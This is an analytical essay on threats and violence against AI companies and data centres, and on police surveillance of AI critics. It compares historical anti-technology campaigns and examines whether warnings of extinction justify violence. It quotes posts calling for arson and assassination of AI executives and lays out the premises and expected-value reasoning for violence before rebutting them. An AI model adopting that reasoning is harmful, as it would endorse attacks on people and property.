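State officials have issued similar warnings. In April 2026, according to Ynet, Colorado officials told police agencies that extreme anti-technology narratives appealed to anarchists, environmental extremists and white supremacists, giving opposing movements a common goal. A California memo in June warned that grievances about AI were mobilising a wide range of threat actors. Lubrano's research supports the view that these groups share a hostility to technology. The claim that they are recruiting among residents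 who oppose data centres is a separate one, and neither quoted warning includes an example of it.

In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) published a December 2025 bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia police department. Analysts there wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centres and posed a physical and cyber threat to the region. The analysts sent the bulletin to police agencies across the country.

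The evidence was mostly news reports and social media posts. One unnamed user had said they wanted to "burn down" data centres. Other examples were a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against machines in *Dune*, from which the Portland vandals also took the title of their leaflets. Such references can therefore accompany vandalism, but the novel has millions of readers and very few of them vandalise offices.

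The analysts acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the Philadelphia area. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had "medium confidence" in their assessment. They also predicted that in the longer term extremists would use cyberattacks on data centres to obtain information or money. This sounds more like ordinary cybercrime than extremism, since someone who wants to burn down a data centre has little reason to steal from it for profit.

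### Protest as a warning sign

The most contested phrase in the Philadelphia bulletin is "disruptive First Amendment activity", which the bulletin lists as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech, assembly and petitions to the government, so the phrase covers at least some lawful conduct. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that he was troubled by the association of AI's critics with terrorists.

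Critics of fusion centers fear that people will stop speaking at meetings if doing so can put them in a police file. There is a precedent in Pennsylvania, where Governor Ed Rendell apologised in 2010 after the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking. Boguslaw also points to a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, known as NSPM-7, which he reads as directing the Justice Department to pursue people for anti-American or anti-capitalist beliefs. He argues that a new label for AI's critics is more dangerous in that climate.

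Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesman for the Philadelphia police, told the Inquirer that the centre's officers routinely analyse publicly available information to identify threats to infrastructure, events, businesses and communities, and share what they find. He declined to comment on the bulletin or say whether officers were still monitoring discussion of data centres. The FBI usually responds to criticism of such monitoring by saying that it investigates crimes and the intent to commit them. Its rules forbid opening an investigation solely because of activity that the First Amendment protects.

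This defence has some merit, since nobody can judge whether a post about burning down a data centre is serious without reading it. But it applies better to an investigation than to a bulletin. An investigator has a suspect, or at least a crime, and must justify each further step. The Philadelphia analysts had no suspect and no crime, and an officer who reads their list learns to see a disruptive protest as a sign of danger.

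An indicator is useful only if attackers show it much more often than other people do. For example, someone photographing a site could be preparing for sabotage, but residents also take photographs to document dust or noise for a planning hearing. Because residents far outnumber saboteurs, nearly every report of someone taking photographs would be a false alarm.

The known cases also count against the idea that protest is a warning sign. The man accused of attacking Altman's home posted on PauseAI's forum but, according to the group, never attended its events, so a search for disruptive protesters would have missed him. Searching for people worried about extinction would have turned up thousands of others along with him.

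In two other cases, people who knew the person raised the alarm: a suspect's mother in the alleged White House plot, and Sam Kirchner's colleagues at Stop AI. The sample is small, and agencies may keep quiet about plots they discover by reading posts. Still, friends and relatives may be less willing to report someone if they think police regard the whole movement as suspect.

AI companies also collect information about their critics. During the lockdown of November 2025, for example, OpenAI's security team knew that Kirchner had been to its offices before. Keeping track of who has visited is ordinary security work. Tracking what people say about a company elsewhere would raise the same objection as the Philadelphia bulletin, and the First Amendment would not limit companies as it does police.

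AI companies and federal agencies may come to share more information about US citizens. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported that industry groups had spent months lobbying for AI to be designated "critical infrastructure", as dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals already are. The designation would make such sharing easier, and Boguslaw's unnamed sources said it would serve largely to step up surveillance of AI's critics.

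The public argument for the status is different. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organisation, argued in a 20-page report in August 2026 that AI had become part of almost every other critical sector and so needed a category of its own. The argument is reasonable, and recent failures of aviation and banking software, reportedly caused by hasty security patches, strengthen it. The unnamed sources were predicting how officials and companies would use the status, and no one can verify those predictions before they have it. Congress or the president could reduce the risk by limiting the exchange to technical faults, intrusions and specific threats.

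### How the threshold changes the count

The Soufan Center (2026), a research organisation that studies security threats, collected posts about data centres, mainly from X and Reddit, with automated tools and by hand. Tom's Hardware reported that the Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language between July 2025 and July 2026, and that the volume jumped in April 2026 and stayed high. Most of the violent threats concerned buildings and equipment, while a small minority named council members or planning commissioners.

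That finding seems to conflict with the police cases, many of which involve threats to officials. The most likely explanation is that councillors report death threats to the police, but hardly anyone reports a stranger on Reddit who says that somebody should burn down a server farm.

| What is counted | Who counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening posts about data centres | The Soufan Center | Hundreds in a year |
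| Police reports linked to data-centre disputes | CNN | More than 100 in about a year |
| Alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks | CNN | About 70 |
| Attacks with intent to kill and a political aim | CSIS | 2, both in April 2026 |
| Attacks probably motivated mainly by fear of extinction | This follows from the evidence in the Altman case | 1, if the allegations are true |

According to Exame, CSIS, a Washington think tank, found no link between the two attackers and no coordinated campaign, and neither attack killed anyone. The headlines "hundreds of violent threats over AI" and "no deaths from anti-AI terrorism" could both be true of the same twelve months.

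Some counts would include the Facebook comment in Troy and others would not. Ynet describes it as one of CNN's 70 cases. The Soufan Center would probably have missed it, because its data come mainly from other platforms. CSIS and the Global Terrorism Database would both leave it out, because nobody acted on it. A list of acts motivated by AI risk would also exclude it, because the accused man's grievance was with the mayor and council, who he said were not listening to the public.

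The attack on Altman's home appears in the strictest counts but does not belong in a tally of threats over data centres, because its targets were a house and an office. The largest collections of threats therefore leave out the best-supported case of violence motivated by fear of extinction, and a rise in the threats they record would not show that such violence was becoming more likely.

Threats can also be counted by the charges prosecutors bring. CBS News examined court records from all 94 federal judicial districts and found that prosecutors had charged 126 people in 2025 with threatening federal and top state officials, over every kind of issue. This figure cannot be compared with CNN's 70 cases to estimate what share of political threats in the United States concern data centres, because CBS News counted defendants in federal court, while CNN counted allegations that were mostly about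 local officials and building sites. One of the 126 defendants is contesting his charges on the ground that he wished officials dead but had no plan to kill them.

*New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* made public a note about threats and attacks probably linked to data centres, written by intelligence staff of the US Capitol Police, who protect Congress. The staff wrote that the force was not investigating any such threats to members of Congress. They still warned that AI policies would probably continue to draw opposition and increase "potential concerns for public officials".

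### Online narratives

In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams examines how hostility to technology spreads on social media. The paper was published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which publishes research on how extremists use the internet. Abrams distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from those who add anti-technology ideas to an existing cause. Both use social media despite their hostility to technology. She argues that their content may draw people towards violence against technology, or let other extremist groups exploit grievances that are often legitimate.

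The evidence consists of selected cases, which can show that such content exists, what it looks like and which movements use it, but not how common it is or how many viewers become violent. Examples chosen to illustrate radicalisation leave out everyone who saw the same posts and did nothing. Abrams therefore writes only that the content "may" create an opening.

To test the idea, researchers would need to follow a sample of accounts over time and compare users who saw a lot of this material with similar users who saw little. They would also have to account for reverse causation, since some of the material is probably a reaction to violence. The Soufan Center found that threatening posts increased from April 2026, the month of the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes, and that each new incident is now amplified far more online than earlier ones were.

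### Surveys on support for violence

No widely reported poll appears to have asked whether people support violence against AI companies. The closest evidence is a 2026 study that GNET quotes as finding "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. Fear of technology covers much more than fear of extinction from AI, and people who support political violence may not support attacks on technology companies. The association also doesn't show that one causes the other, since people who distrust all institutions might both fear technology and be readier to excuse violence.

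Surveys of this kind can easily overstate support for violence, partly because some respondents answer carelessly. Suppose 2% of people really support violence, and 10% of respondents click at random on a five-point scale where two answers indicate support. The random clicks would contribute 4 percentage points and the other respondents 1.8, so measured support would be 5.8%, almost three times the true figure.

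Careless answers can even create an apparent association between fear of technology and support for violence. Suppose also that 20% of attentive respondents say they fear technology, on a similar scale, and that fear has no effect on their support for violence. People who click at random would be overrepresented both among those who report fear and among those who report support, so about 9% of the fearful respondents would appear to support violence, compared with 5% of the others. If most attentive respondents were afraid, the same carelessness would tend to hide a real association.

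*Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues, compared earlier estimates of support for partisan violence, which had a median of 18.5%, with new estimates, which had a median of 2.9% after clarifying the questions and accounting for inattentive respondents. Inattention had also inflated the relationship between support for violence and its supposed predictors about fourfold. The association that GNET quotes may survive such checks, but it needs them before anyone uses it to estimate the danger from people who fear AI.

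Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. One respondent may take "violence against AI companies" to mean a smashed window, and another a murder. A better survey would describe one act, such as throwing a firebomb at an executive's home at night, and ask whether it was justified and whether police should charge the attacker. Westwood and colleagues found that nearly everyone wanted such suspects charged, whatever they had said about violence in general.

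## Earlier violence against technology and what it predicts

Surveys give little idea of how many people would attack an AI company, so researchers often look to earlier campaigns against technology. *Beyond Misuse* connects the Luddites, Ted Kaczynski and the environmental arsonists of the 1990s to the attacks of April 2026. According to the paper, in each case a technology seemed to harm people, legal remedies seemed unavailable, and there was someone visible to blame. The comparison is useful only if the earlier attackers resemble people who fear advanced AI, and most of those attackers do not.

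### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. They destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months, according to *Beyond Misuse*. Knitting frames were already two centuries old, and the Luddites often spared those of employers who paid the customary rates. They objected to employers who used the machines to cut wages and make shoddy goods. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that they had asked for negotiations, regulation and protection before they turned to violence. They resemble people who fear losing their jobs to AI much more than people who fear human extinction from AI.

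Killing came later, in April 1812, when the defenders of Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire fought off a raid and killed two of the attackers. Later that month gunmen ambushed William Horsfall, another Yorkshire mill owner, on his way home, and he died of his wounds. His murder fits a prediction in *Beyond Misuse* that attackers move to easier targets when others become better protected. If people who attack out of fear of AI do the same, guards at company headquarters could shift the danger to university researchers and local officials. However, anger over the deaths at Rawfolds would explain Horsfall's murder just as well.

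Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813, three of them for killing Horsfall. *Beyond Misuse* suggests that such violence receded where regulation and welfare followed in later decades, though historians disagree. This explanation fits Luddism poorly, because the movement was largely over by 1817 and Parliament did not pass its first effective factory law until 1833.

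Machine-breaking sometimes achieved its aim. Economic historians have found that the Swing Riots of 1830, in which English farm workers wrecked threshing machines, significantly delayed the spread of those machines in the affected counties. This is probably the most relevant finding for someone who wants to delay AI, but the delay was local. After Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he made his lace in Devon instead. An AI developer could also move, and someone who fears extinction from AI would need it to slow down everywhere.

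### Kaczynski and intelligent machines

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995. They killed three people and injured 23, according to Smithsonian Magazine, or 24, according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008). The first person killed, in 1985, owned a computer shop, according to A&E. At least three other bombs had targets connected with computing, including one addressed to a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University in 1982, which injured his secretary, and one that almost killed David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, in 1993. But Kaczynski also attacked airlines and a geneticist, and the other two people he killed were an advertising executive and a timber industry lobbyist.

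Kaczynski set out his reasons in a 35,000-word manifesto and threatened to intensify the killings unless newspapers published it, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. One passage in the text that The Washington Post (1995) printed resembles present-day warnings about AI. He asked readers to suppose that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. If the machines then make all their own decisions, he wrote, "the fate of the human race would be at the mercy of the machines".

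Kaczynski thought people would hand over one decision after another to machines because the machines decided better, until society was so complex that switching them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect the machines to seize power. Stop AI also expects that nobody will be able to turn the machines off, but because the machines will have improved themselves. If people kept control of the machines, Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to hold it, and he thought a ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else.

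Even so, AI risk was not Kaczynski's motive. The passage on intelligent machines takes up about three of the manifesto's 232 numbered paragraphs. In the next paragraph he supposed that AI research fails, and he disliked that future just as much, because machines would still take over the simpler work and the system would still force people to be docile. He concluded that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system". Someone who acted chiefly from fear of AI would have far less reason to attack anyone if AI research failed.

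Kaczynski's goal was also different. He wanted to destroy industrial society for the sake of wild nature, and accepted that most people would then have to live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters. He anticipated the objection that a country which slowed down would fall behind rivals such as Japan and China. Campaigners against superintelligence propose a treaty to address this problem, whereas Kaczynski proposed attacking the industrial system in all countries at once, even at the risk of leaving dictators in charge.

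The manifesto may not give his full motive either. In a passage reprinted in Agenda Publications' *Unabomber Condensed*, he wrote that "we've had to kill people" to bring the message before the public. But investigators also found 40,000 handwritten pages of journals in his cabin, and at his sentencing in 1998 prosecutors quoted entries in which he said he was acting out of a desire for revenge and not for the good of humanity. This difference between his public and private accounts is a good reason to look for private writings in the Altman case before relying on the document that the suspect allegedly carried.

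Kaczynski's capture supports the idea that relatives and friends notice signs that police miss. A task force of more than 150 full-time staff failed to identify him from the remains of his bombs. After newspapers published his manifesto, his brother David gave the FBI letters by Kaczynski that matched its style.

Kaczynski still has followers. Lubrano (2026) reports in *War Against Technology* that on 3 April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome whom they accuse of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. The suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly called for the destruction of modern technological society, as Kaczynski did. The description of the case does not mention any particular fear of AI.

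### A Mexican campaign against researchers

The Mexican group Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje, whose name means roughly "individualities tending towards the wild", is a closer match. It began attacking academics in 2011. *Beyond Misuse* counts 13 attacks in its campaign against Mexican universities up to 2013 and says it targeted researchers in nanotechnology and computer science. Lubrano writes that the group has claimed 48 attacks in total and that its activity has declined in recent years.

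The group's early statements were mainly about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. News reports in 2011 described a warning that tiny machines would one day copy themselves without human help and spread out of control. This resembles the fear of superintelligence, since in both cases scientists build something that can multiply or improve itself and people then cannot stop it. Neither disaster has happened yet, so the attacker is reacting to a prediction.

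The rest of the group's record fits an AI-risk motive badly. In 2017 it claimed responsibility for a parcel bomb that injured the head of Codelco, Chile's state copper company, at his home. A copper mine cannot escape human control, but it does destroy wild land, and the group's name suggests that wild land was its deeper concern. The campaign is therefore an earlier case of violence against researchers whose work the attackers thought could run out of control, but fear of AI was not its main motive.

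Researchers also describe the victim of the group's best-known killing differently. Lubrano writes that the group killed a nanotechnology scientist in 2011, while *Beyond Misuse* refers to a claimed lethal attack on a researcher at the Biotechnology Institute of Mexico's national university. These appear to be the same case. If the victim was a biotechnologist, his work was further from the technology the group had warned about most, and the killing is weaker evidence of fear of runaway machines. The group's claim is also weak evidence that it committed the murder, since a group can gain notoriety by claiming a killing that somebody else carried out.

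### Arson with few deaths

Environmental saboteurs have damaged far more property than any of these attackers and killed hardly anyone. The Earth Liberation Front, a secret network of radical environmentalists, carried out 239 significant arsons or bombings between 1995 and 2010, according to *Beyond Misuse*. The FBI estimated that the network and the Animal Liberation Front, an animal rights movement, committed more than 600 crimes in the United States from 1996 to 2002 and caused over $43 million in damage. A few large fires accounted for much of that damage.

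Nobody appears to have died in the Earth Liberation Front's 239 attacks, but such attacks could still kill people. If each attack had the same independent chance of killing someone, the upper 95% confidence limit on that chance would be about 3 in 239, or one in 80. At that rate, a campaign of 80 arsons would be more likely than not to kill somebody.

The network's published guidelines helped keep the number down by requiring members to take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or non-human. Parts of the British animal rights movement dropped this restraint over the 1980s and 1990s, moving from property damage to letter bombs, car bombs and intimidation of researchers and their families. They drove some researchers out of their field. The attacks do not appear to have killed any researchers, but this was probably partly luck, since some of the bombs were placed under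 cars.

Opposition to one technology can also spread to another. The Earth Liberation Front first targeted logging and later destroyed genetically modified crops at university research farms. *Beyond Misuse* treats this as a precedent for attacks on data centres. According to HSToday, such radicals objected to technology mainly on ecological grounds, so a data centre that uses scarce water would be a more natural target for them than a research laboratory that uses little.

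European anarchists have already made that move. In November 2025 a cell set fire to the building site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, near Paris. According to Lubrano, the cell accused Equinix in its statement of complicity in mass surveillance and the war in Gaza. The fire is a clearer case of sabotage than the break-in in Amsterdam a year later, but it had equally little to do with fear of superintelligence. Lubrano also cites Europol, the European Union's police agency, which attributes 36% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025 to left-wing and anarchist groups. The count includes failed and foiled attacks. Most of the attacks targeted property and seldom hurt anyone.

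This history suggests that people who oppose AI will damage property far more often than they kill. However, in the only attack so far with a probable AI-risk motive, prosecutors allege that the attacker meant to kill. Members of the Earth Liberation Front valued life in general and wanted to protect it from particular industries. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to cause everyone's death could reason that killing them would save lives, and might then feel less bound by a rule against harming people. One case is too few to show whether this happens often.

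### The CSIS forecast

McCabe's analysis, published by the think tank CSIS on 22 October 2026, is the most direct attempt to judge from history whether fear of AI will lead to terrorism. It records few attacks, including the shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's home and the firebombing of Altman's, and more vandalism, mostly against licence-plate cameras.

The CSIS analysis also describes existing extremists trying to adopt the issue. Exame reported that members of white supremacist organisations in Michigan and Texas have put up banners and stickers that combine opposition to data centres with antisemitic messages. CSIS does not treat this as evidence that these groups are organising a terrorist campaign against the industry.

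On this account, new terrorist causes emerge when some members of a peaceful movement decide that elections and protests cannot succeed. The main example is the African National Congress (ANC) in South Africa. In 1960, police shot dead 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville and the government banned the ANC. In 1961, ANC members founded an armed wing that began sabotaging government buildings and infrastructure.

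Small radical groups, including those that exist only online, can push people toward violence because members may attack to win the group's approval. Attacks can then inspire others to copy their methods and targets. This is harder to predict with AI because people object to it for different reasons, such as its military uses, surveillance, data centres, unemployment or the risk of extinction. Established extremist movements might take up these complaints, rather than a single anti-AI movement forming around them.

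History also gives reasons to doubt that violence will follow. The anti-nuclear movement of the Cold War remained mostly peaceful, although some of its members destroyed property. Political parties and civic organisations have taken up worries about AI in ordinary debates about jobs, corporate power and privacy, which gives opponents of AI a lawful way to fight it.

McCabe concludes that terrorism motivated by opposition to AI is possible, but that the attacks so far do not amount to a new wave. CSIS found no organisation directing them, and no sign that separate attackers were influencing one another. Several developments would change the assessment:

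- coordination between attackers
- attackers copying each other's methods
- open support for violence in extremist communities or organised groups
- the spread of a belief that protest and elections cannot stop the technology

He recommends protecting vulnerable people and sites while keeping political channels open, and warns against treating peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalisation. He thinks the most important factor is how many of the Americans who fear AI come to see violence as acceptable, rather than how many fear it.

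The forecast is cautious because current conditions are so different from those in South Africa. The harshest known penalty for a protest against superintelligence is a seven-day jail term, and PauseAI and Stop AI can still organise, lobby and campaign. Opponents of data centres have evidence that lawful methods work. They blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch, cited in *Beyond Misuse*. People who fear extinction have won much less, since no government has halted the development of superintelligence. The belief that peaceful methods have failed is therefore more likely to spread among them.

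The finding that attackers have not influenced one another does not rule out influence from attacks unrelated to AI. Lubrano writes that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had earlier called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. If this account is accurate, the suspect in the Altman case may have drawn on an attack that had nothing to do with AI.

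In May 2026, however, he expected low-level sabotage to continue in Europe and North America. He also thought the attack on Altman could inspire others, because attacks on prominent people are meant as examples, while attacks on infrastructure are meant to hasten a collapse. Sabotage did continue, including an anti-capitalist group's attack on Berlin's grid in October, but it was already common, so this only weakly supports the forecast. By early December, no second firebombing of an AI executive's home had been reported.

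### What a few comparisons can predict

The historical cases differ most in how often attacks killed people.

| Campaign | What the attackers opposed | Attacks | Deaths caused | Fear of machines beyond human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Employers who used machines to cut pay | Nearly 1,000 frames broken in three months | One mill owner | No |
| Kaczynski, 1978–95 | Industrial society as a whole | 16 bombs | 3 | Yes, as one worry among many |
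| Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje, from 2011 | Technology that threatens wild nature | 48 claimed | At least one claimed | Yes, mainly about nanotechnology |
| Earth Liberation Front, 1995–2010 | Damage to the environment | 239 arsons or bombings | None known | No |

If opponents of AI carried out 50 attacks over the next decade, and the attacks were as lethal as Kaczynski's, which caused about one death for every five bombs, they would kill nine or ten people. If the attacks resembled the Earth Liberation Front's, they would probably kill nobody. The number of deaths would therefore depend mostly on whether the attackers wanted to kill, and the history of other movements is not enough to determine that.

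Comparisons of this kind are more useful for predicting what an attack might look like than whether one will happen. Very different movements have chosen the same targets: company heads, researchers, and equipment that attackers can reach. These are sensible places to improve security. But researchers chose the cases because they involved violence, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often fear of a technology leads to it. That estimate would require a full list of the technologies people have seriously feared, which nobody has compiled. Four violent campaigns since 1811 would mean that half of those fears led to violence if there had been eight such technologies, but only one in 20 if there had been 80.

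The movement against nuclear weapons is probably the closest match for the fear of extinction from AI, since it also concerned a technology that could kill people on a vast scale. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York to demand disarmament, and hardly any of them ever attacked anyone. Nuclear energy attracted some violence for other reasons. In 2012, for instance, Italian anarchists shot the head of a nuclear engineering company in the leg because they saw him as representing a system they hated. The comparison suggests that a very large movement can fear mass death for decades without producing many killers. But individuals can still be dangerous without a movement behind them, as Kaczynski was for 17 years.

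*Beyond Misuse* does not claim to predict how often violence will occur or when. CSIS gives no probability or deadline either, so no one can score its forecast. But its warning signs could be turned into forecasting questions, such as whether, by the end of 2027, a court filing will quote someone who attacked an AI developer citing the firebombing of Altman's home as an inspiration. A yes would be evidence of the imitation that CSIS has not yet found.

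## Whether warnings of extinction lead to violence

McCabe's forecast treats the belief that protest and elections cannot stop AI as a warning sign. Someone who holds that belief and also expects AI to kill everyone might decide that violence is justified. After the attack on Altman's home, several prominent commentators said that public warnings of extinction had led to it. Campaigners replied that violence does not follow from the warnings.

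### The argument and its premises

Opponents of AI regulation spell out the argument for violence most often. They want to show that campaigners who accept it are dangerous and that those who reject it don't believe their own warnings. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected examples from social media. One poster wrote that if AI's leaders will probably bring about extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Another asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why she didn't bomb a data centre.

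The argument needs at least five premises:

1. Advanced AI will kill everyone, or almost certainly will, unless somebody stops it.
2. Lawful means will not stop it in time.
3. An attack would stop it, or delay it enough to matter.
4. It is permissible to kill or endanger a few people to save many more.
5. A private individual may act on his or her own judgement that the other four are true.

According to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that certainty makes arguments about extinction prone to stir up violence. He may be right about psychology, since people who are certain of doom have less reason to wait. But the argument for violence does not depend on certainty. Someone who puts the total risk at only 10% could still think an attack would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, multiply that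 by eight billion people, and count 8,000 lives saved on average. By the same arithmetic, an attack that discredited the campaign for a treaty and raised the chance of extinction by one in a million would lead to 8,000 more deaths on average. Nobody can estimate such small effects well enough to know whether an attack would raise or lower the risk.

The second premise is harder for campaigners to dismiss, because no government has halted the development of superintelligence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) cites the international system that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility. In the LessWrong comments, one reader objected that this system came after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and wondered whether AI would need a catastrophe too. Another asked what people should do if the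 law refuses to act. Lawful campaigning has not succeeded after a few years, but that is a short time for securing an international treaty.

Yudkowsky concentrates on the third premise. He argues that a ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in other countries just as easily. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, someone else would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips, and if one researcher died, another would make a similar discovery within months. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, whereas stopping one coal-fired power station does prevent a little warming.

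This is a strong case against attacking one executive, but a weaker one against a wider campaign of sabotage, because Yudkowsky accepts that a partial shutdown might gain a little time, and someone who expects a treaty soon might value even that. Another reader suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives out of the industry. Intimidation by animal rights extremists drove some British researchers out of their field, but AI companies pay very high salaries and could replace people more easily than a small area of animal research could.

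The document attributed to the man accused of attacking Altman's home suggests that he wanted to inspire imitators more than he wanted to delay AI development. In a passage quoted by a reader, the writer said he had to show that he was "fully sincere" in his message.

The fifth premise fails even for people who accept the rest, because experts disagree so widely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, wrote that people who know their estimate of the danger is far above that of most experts should be cautious about extreme action. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If many people can each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefit. For example, if 1,000 people consider an attack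 that would do harm, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 63%.

Governments can make the same mistake, but they have to persuade legislators, courts and allies first. Yudkowsky adds that lawful force is predictable, so people can learn the rules and avoid punishment. They cannot do that with a stranger who has a private theory about who deserves to die. One reader replied that states can also be capricious, and that Parliament had better grounds for using force against Charles I than he had as king for using it himself. The reader added that people with no lawful recourse will act in self-defence, and hoped that the clear thinkers among them would not hold back. So not everyone who discusses the subject believes that violence is always wrong, though nearly all the campaign leaders do.

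### Yudkowsky's proposal in Time

Yudkowsky (2023) published his article in Time on 29 March, the day the Future of Life Institute released its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, governments would close the large computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and cap the computing power used to train any AI, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient.

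In its disputed passage on enforcement, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argues that if a country outside an agreement banning large AI training runs were building a computing cluster, governments should fear a "shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the ban, and be willing to destroy the site by airstrike. It also calls for nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

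Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a state would carry out the airstrike after many states had agreed on a ban and diplomacy had failed, as he later spelled out. He did not invite private individuals to attack anything. Opponents often shorten the proposal to "bombing datacenters", a phrase Yudkowsky says he never used and regards as a fabricated quotation. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan wrote that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers", but did not mention the treaty.

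A fairer objection, made by one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the policy would apply even to countries that never signed the treaty. Another commenter replied that states might also use force against a country that openly built biological weapons without having joined the convention against them. A third noted that Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war, although neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

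The policy's merits depend heavily on how likely extinction is. One critic on the forum thought it made sense for people who put the danger above 99% but was "absolutely insane" for those who, like the critic, put it below 20%. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* drew the lines at about 1% and 50%. These arguments are about what governments should do, and someone can think the policy is reckless without believing that it encourages murder.

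Yudkowsky has been less careful in speech. In a podcast interview before the article appeared, he imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. According to a reply quoted in the LessWrong comments, he later took this back, apologised for the wording, and said he had been trying to picture a world that survived, not recommending a policy. He now says conventional missiles would be enough and nobody should break the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

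A reader who takes from the article only that AI will kill everyone and that a data centre can be a legitimate target might still decide to attack one without waiting for governments to act. But the April attack was on a house and an office, and the article did not propose attacking either.

### Blame after the April attack

After the attack, Ball wrote that "the rhetoric of the pause/stop crowd is out of control", according to the news report *'Existential risk'*. The AI Daily Brief reported that he also complained that campaigners' condemnations of violence sounded like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice". He objected, too, that people in this movement had called him and others murderers and traitors. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued that activism by non-experts now does little good, since experts are already discussing the danger, and that it risks setting off violence.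 The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that people who preach an apocalypse are morally and legally responsible for what their followers do.

Critch is comparing harms and benefits, so his argument can be right even if campaigners are blameless. But experts probably would not have had so much political attention without public campaigns. Andreessen's legal claim is very weak in the United States, because a prediction that AI will kill everyone does not come close to meeting the First Amendment's test for incitement.

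Tan made the fullest case that campaigners had caused the attack. He called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology, and noted that the accused had recommended a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares four months earlier and had described extinction as "nearly certain". He also called the accused a PauseAI member who held six "community roles". PauseAI says the accused had no role. Both statements may be accurate, because a "role" on Discord is a label attached to an account, which users can often choose themselves, and not a position in an organisation.

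The most damaging line in Tan's article is a remark he attributes to a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that people should "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". If the quotation is accurate, the remark is more than a warning, because it specifies an act and a target. Tan offers no evidence that the accused had heard it.

PauseAI condemned the attack and said its moderators had warned the accused over the one message they considered ambiguous, then banned him after the attack. It said one moderator had begun deleting his messages, as is usual for a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

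Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, wrote that killing in the name of a cause makes leaders "feel like cowards caving to terrorists" if they support that cause, according to The AI Daily Brief. David Krueger, an AI researcher, expected terrorism to discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI safety, told potential attackers, "please do not. There are actual ways to help."

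Tan and others noticed that many of these replies say violence would not work, and concluded that the campaigners would approve of it if it did. Mowshowitz answers that nearly everyone agrees such violence is immoral, so people spend their time on the less obvious point that it would not work. He says he would condemn it even if it worked. When asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI, Yudkowsky said he had not claimed that and linked to his older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

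A practical argument may also be more likely to influence the people who most need to hear it. Tan quotes a college essay in which the accused wrote that he gave "very little credence to intentions if the results do not match". Somebody who thinks like that rejects the idea that some acts are wrong regardless of their results, so only a claim about results could change his mind. It is best to make both arguments, as Mowshowitz does.

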